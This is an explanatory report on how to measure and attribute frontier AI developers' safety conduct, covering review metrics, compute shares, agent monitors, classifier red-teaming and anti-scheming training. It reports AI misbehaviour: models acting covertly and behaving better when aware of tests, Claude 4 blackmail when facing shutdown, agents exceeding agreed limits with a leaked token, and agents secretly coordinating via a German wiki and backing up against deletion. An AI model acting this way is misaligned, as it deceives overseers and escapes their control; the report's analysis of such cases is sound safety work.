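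Comparing the defects recorded at different levels of review can mislead, because companies presumably review risky work more closely. Suppose 1,000 difficult code changes get a careful review and 1,000 simple ones get none. Of the difficult changes, 100 have defects, and reviewers find 80. Of the simple ones, 30 have defects, and 10 come to light later. The company would record at least 80 defects in reviewed work and only 10 in unreviewed work, so review might seem to make things worse, even though it kept 80 defects out of the finished product. Giving a sample from each group the same thorough audit afterward would uncover more of the hidden defects. To measure the effect of review itself, the company would have to randomly assign levels of review to comparable changes, which it might reasonably refuse to do with risky ones.

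These measures are also hard to define consistently. Researchers may disagree about whether an analysis is flawed, even though programmers can usually agree on whether code has a bug. A "review" may be a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another.

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring researcher time with software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, for example as designing experiments, writing code, instructing an AI system or checking its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. Time spent checking is especially informative now that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

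The share of time researchers spend on review can rise while each change gets less scrutiny. If that share goes from 10% to 20%, but AI produces five times as many changes, the time per change drops by 60%. Better tools could make up for the lost time, or reviewers could be approving changes they haven't read properly. Software that monitors employees' screens can't detect how hard they are concentrating or record the thinking they do away from the computer. Employees may also object to being monitored all day.

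The third metric is how a company splits its computing power between activities such as training, experiments, evaluation, running models for employees and serving customers. Companies already track most of this to manage costs, so the extra work is mainly classifying it. Chan and colleagues propose the metric as a sign of automation, because AI is probably doing more of the research if computing power for models used by staff grows relative to that for models serving customers. But this ratio would also rise if customers left.

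People also use the split to judge how much a company invests in safety, but the result depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a made-up example of the disclosure they want from companies, with capabilities research at 64% of all compute, other research at 4%, and misuse classifiers at 4%. If all the other research is safety research, the company could report its safety share as 4% of all compute, as 6% of research compute, or as 8% of all compute with the classifiers included.

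### Models used inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. It includes models that the public can also use, because the risk comes from the model's work and access. California already requires quarterly summaries of risk assessments of internal use, but its law doesn't specify what developers should disclose about these deployments.

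The proposed disclosures cover four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, where their abilities differ, how they score on a few benchmarks for AI research, and what share of internal use they account for.
- **Usage:** what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** what safeguards apply, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment.
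- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, what behaviour it monitors for, how it plans to respond, and how it updates its practices.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish most of this information only in summary. Developers would tell auditors and regulators which model family an internal model belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. They would publish compute figures in normalised form, if at all. Regulators, or outside parties bound by confidentiality agreements, would get raw quantities such as hours of chip use, along with anything that might intensify competition. The public would learn that models write code or generate training data, while trusted third parties would learn exactly where in the training process this happens and how much autonomy the models have. Developers would report benchmark scores with each major internal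 update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Developers can reasonably restrict details about the training process, since competitors could copy it. The case for restricting details about agents' autonomy is weaker. A statement such as "Agents usually work for several hours without direction" would help a competitor very little but matters a good deal to anyone judging the risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a disclosure could bring public or regulatory scrutiny, but sparing a developer embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold it from the public.

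### The 26% of research that Claude leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published some figures of this kind about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. The best-known result is that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February.

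The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that at this level a person gives a general instruction and supervises, and the AI can do most of the job itself. At AL3, the AI does large parts of the work, but a person directs it closely. More than 90% of the work, including the 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

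IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

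The 26% is therefore a share of the AI R&D work that these categories represent, not of all Anthropic's work, its code, or its researchers' hours. Its meaning also depends on how the categories are weighted. If each of the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, but those 98 could take up much more or much less than a quarter of the staff's time.

AI also changes what work a company does. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. Suppose people on a team lead 100 tasks, and the team then has Claude lead 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Claude now leads 26% of the team's tasks, even though people still lead all of the original 100.

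Using Claude to rate Claude's work adds another uncertainty. The rater might overrate its own model family or rely on records in which agents had overstated their contribution. It could also underrate Claude's role by treating routine human approval as close direction. Small errors would matter because so much of the work is just below the threshold. At least 64% was at AL3, and if the rater had placed a tenth of that one level too low, the true share led by Claude would be about 32% rather than 26%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The company could reduce that risk by having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings, then publishing how often the two sets of ratings agreed. It would also need to re-rate old records whenever it changed the rating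 model, or a change of rater could look like a change in the work.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for modest rating errors to explain, so Claude's role very probably grew. It is much less clear whether that counts for or against Anthropic's safety. More automation could free researchers to spend time on oversight, or leave them supervising work they no longer understand.

### What the 6% and 12% measure

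Anthropic's two figures for the share of compute used for safety have different denominators. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI itself. If the first total includes the research carried out by AI, that research used at most about half of the compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research, which misleadingly makes the two figures look like the ends of a range.

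The numerator was safety work, and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations as examples. A company could devote a lot of compute to such research and little to monitoring its own agents, or the reverse, so neither percentage measures how much compute goes to monitoring.

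Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also notes that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. The sample covered only 13 to 20 July, and one week may not be representative. If safety work used 6 of 100 units of compute and a large training run then added 50 units to the total, safety's share would fall to 4% without any cut in safety research.

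According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which went to people.

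Complete coverage is an achievement, but the block rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many bad actions the monitor missed. The 50 cases could also reflect how much time the reviewers have, in which case the number would stay at 50 however badly the agents behaved. Publishing how many cases met a fixed standard for human review, and how many of those a person read, would make the count more useful.

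### Secrecy, competition and relabelling

Even a company that cooperates with outsiders may keep most of the evidence secret. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

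The safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which ones are justified by safety. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Companies sometimes decide they can publish more than they used to. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The next month, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that labs rarely share such data. Loss measures the model, not the company's conduct, but a developer may likewise be more willing to publish measures of its conduct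 after a competitor does.

Publication could also intensify competition. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one developer reveals a large shift of compute toward internal use, others may feel they have to follow. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. These figures would help governments track the pace of automation, but if only the aggregates were public, outsiders could not credit or blame individual developers for how careful they were. Each developer could publish simple measures of its procedures with much less risk. For example, a competitor gains little from knowing that human experts reviewed 40% of the changes to a training process.

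Relabelling other research as safety work is harder to prevent. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can verify the quantity of compute by counting chips and checking logs, but deciding what a job was for takes judgement. Research that makes a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and more profitable. If a company used 6% of its research compute purely for safety and another 10% for work with both benefits, it could report either 6% or 16% as safety research without misstating any quantity.

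Dean and Larsen would count work with any capability benefit as capabilities research. They would also have companies describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as something else, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute used by such projects were mislabelled, 30 independent draws would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the company's description. Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, it is accurate enough for their main purpose of verifying large cuts in capabilities research, such as from 66% of compute to 20%, but far too imprecise to confirm a safety share of 6%.

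## How much of a change in a metric is the developer's doing

Figures on compute, staffing and review show what a developer did about safety, but not what difference those actions made. To judge that, a reader has to compare a metric's actual value with the value it would have had if the developer had acted differently. Nobody observes the second value, so any claim about credit or blame depends on an estimate of it.

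### Defining the developer's effect

The developer's effect on a metric is the expected value of the metric with a given action, minus its expected value without that action, all else equal:

effect = E[M with the action] − E[M without the action]

M is the metric, such as the share of agent runs that end in a failure. E is the average over chance, including chance differences between training runs. For a failure rate, a negative effect is an improvement.

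Several things that affect a metric usually change between two reports. A more capable model may succeed at harmful actions that its predecessor tried and failed to carry out, or it may make fewer careless mistakes, so greater capability can raise or lower a failure rate. Users give a model harder work as they come to trust it, and attackers learn from each other. The developer may have changed the test, as xAI did with its honesty test for Grok 4.20, or got better at detecting failures. Two training runs with the same recipe also produce somewhat different models.

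A changed test is the easiest of these to handle, because the developer can run the old model on the new test. Chance is harder to account for. If the failure rates of models trained with the same recipe have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A fall of 2 points from one release to the next could therefore easily be due to chance.

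The definition also requires a specific action, because two things the developer does, such as adding a filter and training a more capable model, may have opposite effects on the same metric.

### A two-point fall and an eight-point effect

Suppose an old model fails in 4% of runs. Its successor fails in 10% without its new safeguards and in 2% with them. Someone comparing the published reports would see a fall of 2 points, but the safeguards' effect is 8 points, because the new model would otherwise have failed in 10% of runs:

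2 − 4 = (2 − 10) + (10 − 4)

The last bracket is a 6-point rise. It covers everything that differs between the old model as released and the new model without its new safeguards. If the tasks and the test stayed the same, most of the rise probably comes from greater capability.

Someone deciding whether the safeguards were worthwhile needs their 8-point effect, while a customer deciding whether to move to the new model needs the 2-point net change. The developer chose to train the more capable model, so it can't take credit for the 8 points and attribute the 6-point offset to technological progress. If we are judging its decision to replace the old model with the new one, safeguards included, its effect is only 2 points.

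The visible change can also go in the opposite direction from the developer's effect. If the new model had failed in 5% of runs with its safeguards, the published rate would have risen by one percentage point, even though the safeguards had halved the new model's failure rate.

The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. Perhaps no developer would have released a frontier model without new safeguards. If ordinary practice would have been to add a basic filter that cut the rate to 5%, the developer's additional work lowered it by another 3 points. Both baselines, no new safeguards and ordinary practice, are defensible, but a figure for the effect of safeguards means little unless the developer says which one it used.

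### Dividing credit between two safeguards

Developers usually add several safeguards at once, and these often stop some of the same failures. Suppose a model fails 40% of adversarial tests with no safeguards, 10% with safeguard A, 16% with safeguard B, and 4% with both. Together, the safeguards reduce the failure rate by 36 percentage points. Alone, A reduces it by 30 points and B by 24, for a total of 54. Crediting each safeguard with its reduction alone therefore counts 18 points twice.

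The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, for sharing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Applied to safeguards, his method credits each one with the average of what it contributes when added first and when added second.

| Order of addition | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 points | 6 points |
| B, then A | 12 points | 24 points |
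| Average | 21 points | 15 points |

The averages add up to 36, and each safeguard has in effect given up half of the 18 points that they share.

The overlap in this example comes entirely from counting in points. A stops three-quarters of the failures that reach it whether or not B is present (40 to 10, or 16 to 4), and B stops three-fifths with or without A. A developer could report those proportions and avoid the question of order. This fails when the proportion one safeguard stops depends on whether the other is present, for instance when both are good at catching crude attacks and useless against subtle ones.

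The average is a convention for sharing credit, and it is the wrong number for some decisions. If the developer is thinking of dropping B to save money while keeping A, the relevant figure is the 6-point rise in the failure rate, from 4% to 10%, rather than B's 15-point share. The method also needs a result for every combination of safeguards. Two safeguards have four combinations, but ten have 1,024, so a developer with many safeguards would have to estimate the averages from a sample of orders.

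### Estimating the value nobody observed

The simplest way to measure a safeguard's effect is to switch it off and repeat the test. This assumes that everything else stays the same, including the attacks. That holds in a laboratory if the testers use a fixed set of prompts. In real use, attackers adapt their prompts to the defences they meet, so prompts collected with the safeguard on are a poor guide to what attackers would have tried with it off.

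To measure the effect of one part of safety training, a developer has to train the model again without that part and assume that the two runs differ in nothing else that matters. Chance variation between runs weakens that assumption, and repeating a full frontier training run usually costs too much. Developers can run the experiment on a smaller model or a late stage of training, but then they have to argue that the result also applies to the full training run.

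Random assignment works in live use because if a developer gives a safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users, the two halves should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. However, the groups must not affect each other, which is unlikely when some users are attackers. An attacker blocked by the safeguard can open another account or pass on a trick that worked. Detecting changes in rare failures also requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2 failures per 100,000 runs to 1, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2.4 million runs in each group. And where the possible harm is severe, it would be hard to justify leaving half the users without a safeguard that probably works.

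A staged release avoids some of that difficulty, since everyone gets the safeguard eventually. Kasirzadeh recommended staging for highly capable models as a precaution, starting in tightly controlled settings and expanding only after a safety evaluation at each step. Staging also allows a comparison between users who have a safeguard and those who don't yet. Suppose the failure rate falls from 3% to 2% among users who get a new filter in March, and from 3% to 2.4% over the same weeks among users still waiting for it. The filter's effect is then about 0.4 percentage points, because the rate fell by 0.6 points without it. This assumes that the rate would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. It may not have, because the first groups to get access are often employees or vetted customers, who may not resemble the public.

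Outsiders can compare one developer's models with another's. If one developer's failure rate fell by 5 points over a year and every other developer's fell by 3, the extra 2 points might reflect something that developer did. But developers copy each other, so a company that invents and publishes a good safeguard will improve its competitors' results and shrink its own apparent effect. The models also differ in nearly everything, so a gap between them can't be attributed to one safeguard. For example, the compliance rates that Bowen and colleagues measured can show that GPT-4o answered more dangerous chemistry requests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not which decisions by the two companies caused the difference.

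### Why a filter is easier to credit than training data

Because a filter sits outside the model, the developer can send the same prompts through the same model with the filter on and then off. Any difference beyond the randomness of the model's answers is the filter's effect, and variation between training runs doesn't affect the comparison. The filter also records each thing it blocks, and staff can check those records.

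A change in training data affects the model's weights as a whole, so it can have effects that nobody was checking for. Later stages of training may strengthen or remove those effects. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not tested whether the gains from its automated alignment training would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Some methods rank training examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour, but the rankings are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for real data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) addresses this by planting a small number of harmful examples in a large clean dataset and measuring how well a method finds them. This is a fair test of the method, although a few planted examples may be easier to find than many mildly bad ones.

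None of this makes filters the more important safeguard, though a company that rewards only what it can measure cleanly might treat them as if they were.

### Anthropic's test of its classifiers

The best-documented estimate for a filter comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which tested two language models that guard a third. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the guarded model's output as it appears and can stop it midway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

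In the main automated test, the researchers combined jailbreak techniques to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ten questions related to chemical weapons. They reported results on 5,681 attempts using techniques that the classifiers had not been trained on. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and less than 5% with them, a drop of more than 81 percentage points. Both conditions used the same model and attacks, so this difference comes close to meeting the definition of an effect given above.

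The researchers had discarded every prompt that failed on a version of Claude without safety training, so the 86% does not estimate how often jailbreaks work in general. The classifiers' effect is informative only alongside their drawbacks, since a filter that blocked everything would score even better. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

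Anthropic had tested an earlier version against human attackers. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported attacks got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but it relied on a bug that let text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

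This is strong evidence that the system was hard to break, but it doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed, because no second group attacked an unguarded model under the same terms. That early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

Sharma and colleagues later measured the parts of the system by replaying a random 10% of the red-teamers' prompts against four configurations. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against the model with no safety training, 14% after safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Crediting each safeguard with the drop that followed its addition gives safety training 2 percentage points, the input classifier 12 and the output classifier 1.5. But the researchers added the safeguards in only one order. The output classifier came last, when few attacks were left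 to catch, and might have been credited with most of the 12 points if it had been added before the input classifier.

The starting figure of 16% is strangely low for a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers, so even a fully compliant model often gave a harmless answer. Without classifiers to evade, the attackers would have asked more directly and presumably succeeded far more often. This probably explains much of why classifiers of the same general kind had an effect of 13.5 points on these prompts and over 81 points in the automated test, although the classifiers also differed.

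*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a successor system refused 0.05% of production queries, compared with the earlier figure of 0.38%. Red-teamers again found no universal jailbreak, this time with eight questions. The fall in refusals is probably real, but the earlier figure was an increase in the share of conversations refused, while the later one is a share of queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so the two figures would differ somewhat even for the same filter.

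### Training models not to scheme

Measuring the effect of safety training is more difficult, even when the developer can compare the same model before and after training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises an experiment with Apollo Research on scheming, which is when a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

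OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of anti-scheming principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and to refuse and escalate if it can't comply. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, spanning more than 180 environments, that other people had built separately from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

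On a separate OpenAI test using conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI describes this as a smaller reduction. It is smaller than the reduction in o3's covert actions in relative terms (55% against 97%), but larger in percentage points (17.2 against 12.6). OpenAI cautions against comparing the two results directly because the tests use different methods.

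Covert actions probably fell partly because the models were aware that they were being tested. The researchers checked this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being evaluated and rarer when they inserted them. This awareness had also increased after the anti-scheming training.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model acts covertly in 5% of runs when it recognises a test and in 15% when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, its overall rate is 13%. If training raises recognition to 70% and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 8%, although the model is just as likely as before to act covertly with a real user. In this example, greater recognition alone could not bring the rate below 5%, so a result of 0.4% would require some real change in behaviour. OpenAI's announcement doesn't separate the part of the actual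 fall due to test recognition from the part due to changed behaviour.

If the training also caused the extra awareness, then in a sense it caused the whole fall, and by the definition above the developer's effect on o3's test score is the full 12.6 points. People care about the effect on what the model does for users, which may be much smaller. Awareness also rose with ordinary capability training, so a developer could report scheming rates that fall with each release without doing any anti-scheming work.

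Training might eliminate scheming or teach a model to scheme more carefully, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two look the same from outside. To tell them apart, the researchers relied on reading the models' reasoning, and Apollo needed special access because OpenAI normally keeps that reasoning hidden. An outsider with only the before-and-after rates could not have discovered the role of awareness.

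### Tracing a behaviour back to training

In the classifier and scheming experiments, the researchers measured the effect of a safeguard. In 2026, several groups instead started with an unwanted behaviour and looked for the training choice that caused it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless change in ChatGPT's answers. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with later models. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. However, users had chosen that personality, and its instructions called for playful language, so the difference didn't prove that training had caused it.

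The company then examined the reward signal it had used to train the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. During training, the words also became more common in samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. OpenAI concluded that the increased use had spread from the one setting where it was rewarded. This account is convincing, but the company doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the increase disappeared.

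Anthropic retrained its models after Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail or just failed to discourage it. They now think the second explanation is mostly right, because nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat and did not carry over to settings where models use tools and act on their own.

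To close the gap, the researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the test. The average rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. A much smaller dataset, in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, brought it down to about 1%. They then removed steps from the process that produced this second dataset and trained again each time. Without the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, it was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on that step.

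These results also show how a developer can improve a metric without improving the model much. Training on larger and better sets of test-like scenarios eventually brought the rate down to about 1% too, but the resulting models did worse on a broader alignment assessment than the model trained on advice. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way.

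The most complete chain of evidence concerns OLMo 2, an open model from AllenAI. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that the model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, each run 100 times, the model gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, up from close to zero before the last stage of training.

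In that stage, the model had learned from 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. To find which pairs caused the change in behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between the better and worse responses in each pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change. Many pairs near the top were responses to harmful requests, with the one that complied marked as better. Nobody had planted these pairs, which came from an automated process where 20 language models wrote the responses and another graded them.

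Xiao and Aranguri repeated the last stage of training several times with different changes to the data. They also made the same changes to randomly chosen pairs, as a control.

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful responses, pairs chosen at random | Harmful responses, top-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 6.67% | 2.86% |
| Reverse which response is better | 4.96% | 1.66% |

In the headline results, removing the pairs chosen by the ranking reduced the original 7.63% rate by 63%, and reversing them reduced it by 78%. Reversing random pairs also reduced the rate by 35%, so only part of the 78% came from finding the right pairs. Compared with the random controls, using the ranking lowered the rate by a further 3.8 percentage points for removal and 3.3 for reversal. Reversal also lowered the model's mathematics scores, whichever pairs were chosen.

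The controls also indicate roughly how much the rate varies by chance. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.18%, while removing 30,000 gave 6.67%. The stated margins of error are about half a point, but they account only for the choice of prompts. Much of the 1.5-point gap is probably ordinary variation between training runs, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between single runs.

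Xiao and Aranguri could do this work as outsiders because AllenAI publishes its training data and intermediate versions of the model. They say no other recent, competitive open model comes with both. For a closed frontier model, only the developer or someone it gives access to could run the same experiment.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that developers can't fairly be held responsible for learned behaviour at all. Matthias made the classic case in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that they can no longer, in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so they can't be morally responsible or liable for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility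 cannot bridge.

The argument rests on a sound moral intuition. We normally excuse people for results they could neither foresee nor control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the conclusion as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible. This version is easier to defend because developers plainly have some control.

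A developer can often estimate how frequently a model will fail in a certain way, even though it usually can't predict which run will fail or exactly how. If it expects about 2% of runs to fail that way, it can decide whether that rate is acceptable. Similarly, a drug company doesn't know which patients will suffer a side effect, but it is still responsible for the quality of its trials, the warning on the packet and the decision to sell. Safety metrics mostly concern rates, which are easier to predict than individual failures.

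Before a model does anything, developers also choose its data, rewards, tests, safeguards and conditions of release. Experiments like those above show that such choices can have large, measurable effects. People at AllenAI decided to let language models write and grade OLMo 2's training data, though nobody there decided that the model should comply with harmful requests that came with a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of ranking all 378,341 pairs at about $30 of computing time. The method didn't exist when AllenAI trained the model, so not using it doesn't make AllenAI careless, but a developer that skipped such a cheap check today would have a poor excuse.

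As a defender of Matthias could point out, showing that a developer's choice caused a behaviour does not show that the developer deserves blame. The developer's effect, as defined here, does not take foresight into account, so a developer may have a large effect without being at fault. OpenAI, for example, caused the goblins but had no reason to expect them. But a developer can still have a duty to explain what happened and prevent a repetition, even if it could not have foreseen the first case. OpenAI explained the goblins, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

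Matthias's argument still mostly holds for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. One example may be the agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The argument is weaker once a developer has seen the behaviour. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. From then on, the company knew about the habit and had chosen how to handle it. If the habit had been dangerous, OpenAI would have had to defend its decision to release the model.

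## Attributing a single incident

Retraining experiments and filter tests estimate how a developer's choice changes a failure rate. But a serious incident happens once, in conditions nobody can fully recreate. The people affected want to know who is to blame, which depends on whose model acted (provenance), which conditions led to the act (cause), and who had a duty to prevent it (responsibility).

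Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise in which agents went beyond the agreed limits 19 times. According to OpenAI (2026), two of these involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one of them Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. The provenance is clear because Sol took the action. But the other agent helped cause the incident by exposing the token, and AISI had designed the test and deliberately enabled internet access.

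### Whose agents took over the wiki

In late August 2026, researchers searching for signs of unauthorised agent activity found thousands of odd edits to DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the researchers included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher. The team rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE reports that they counted roughly 17,000 agent posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and roughly 18,000 including posts on a few other sites.

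Most of the clues pointing to OpenAI were weak individually. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, and about half seemed to refer to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type that name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The agents were swapping answers to timed research questions and trying to predict the next ones, which looks like training or testing by a developer but doesn't show which one.

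The best evidence was that the editing stopped the day after the wiki began to receive visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco. The visits began on 21 June and looked like a person browsing. The editing had been going on for about 30 days, so if its end had nothing to do with the visits, the chance of it falling on the day after the first one would be roughly 1 in 30. A moderator had also been deleting pages that month, but the agents had responded by making backups, so the deletions are a less likely reason for the sudden stop. An impostor could have chosen the names and rented the servers, but could not easily have browsed from OpenAI's network.

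The team published its data, and the software developer Simon Willison turned it into a public, searchable database. Others then used the wiki to find more sites. Satter and Seetharaman (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed findings from six sets of investigators for Reuters. Many of the investigators had looked for identical strings of text posted elsewhere around the same time, similar usernames, or the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. One investigator listed 18 new sites and Von Arx's group listed 23, but Reuters could not verify every claim. Such matches can show that the same agents probably used two sites, but not whose agents they were, so attributing the additional sites to OpenAI depends largely on the evidence from the wiki.

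OpenAI at first said it couldn't respond to a report it had not seen. After Reuters published the story, the company acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the company did not say what it had known or when. It also did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the number of sites. Outsiders therefore had confirmation that the agents were OpenAI's, but not of which model was involved, what its task was or which team started the runs. Without those details, they could say little about the cause.

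### Records that would identify an agent

Attributing the wiki posts depended heavily on luck. The agents used revealing names on a site that kept its edit history, and people at OpenAI visited the site from the company's own network. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution and specifying what data developers must preserve.

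To trace an act on an outside website to its source, a developer would need a log of every outgoing connection, with the time, the destination and an identifier for the agent run that made it. It would also need a second record linking that identifier to the model version, the task, the safeguards in force and whoever started the run. It would have to keep both records long enough for a victim to notice the damage and ask about it.

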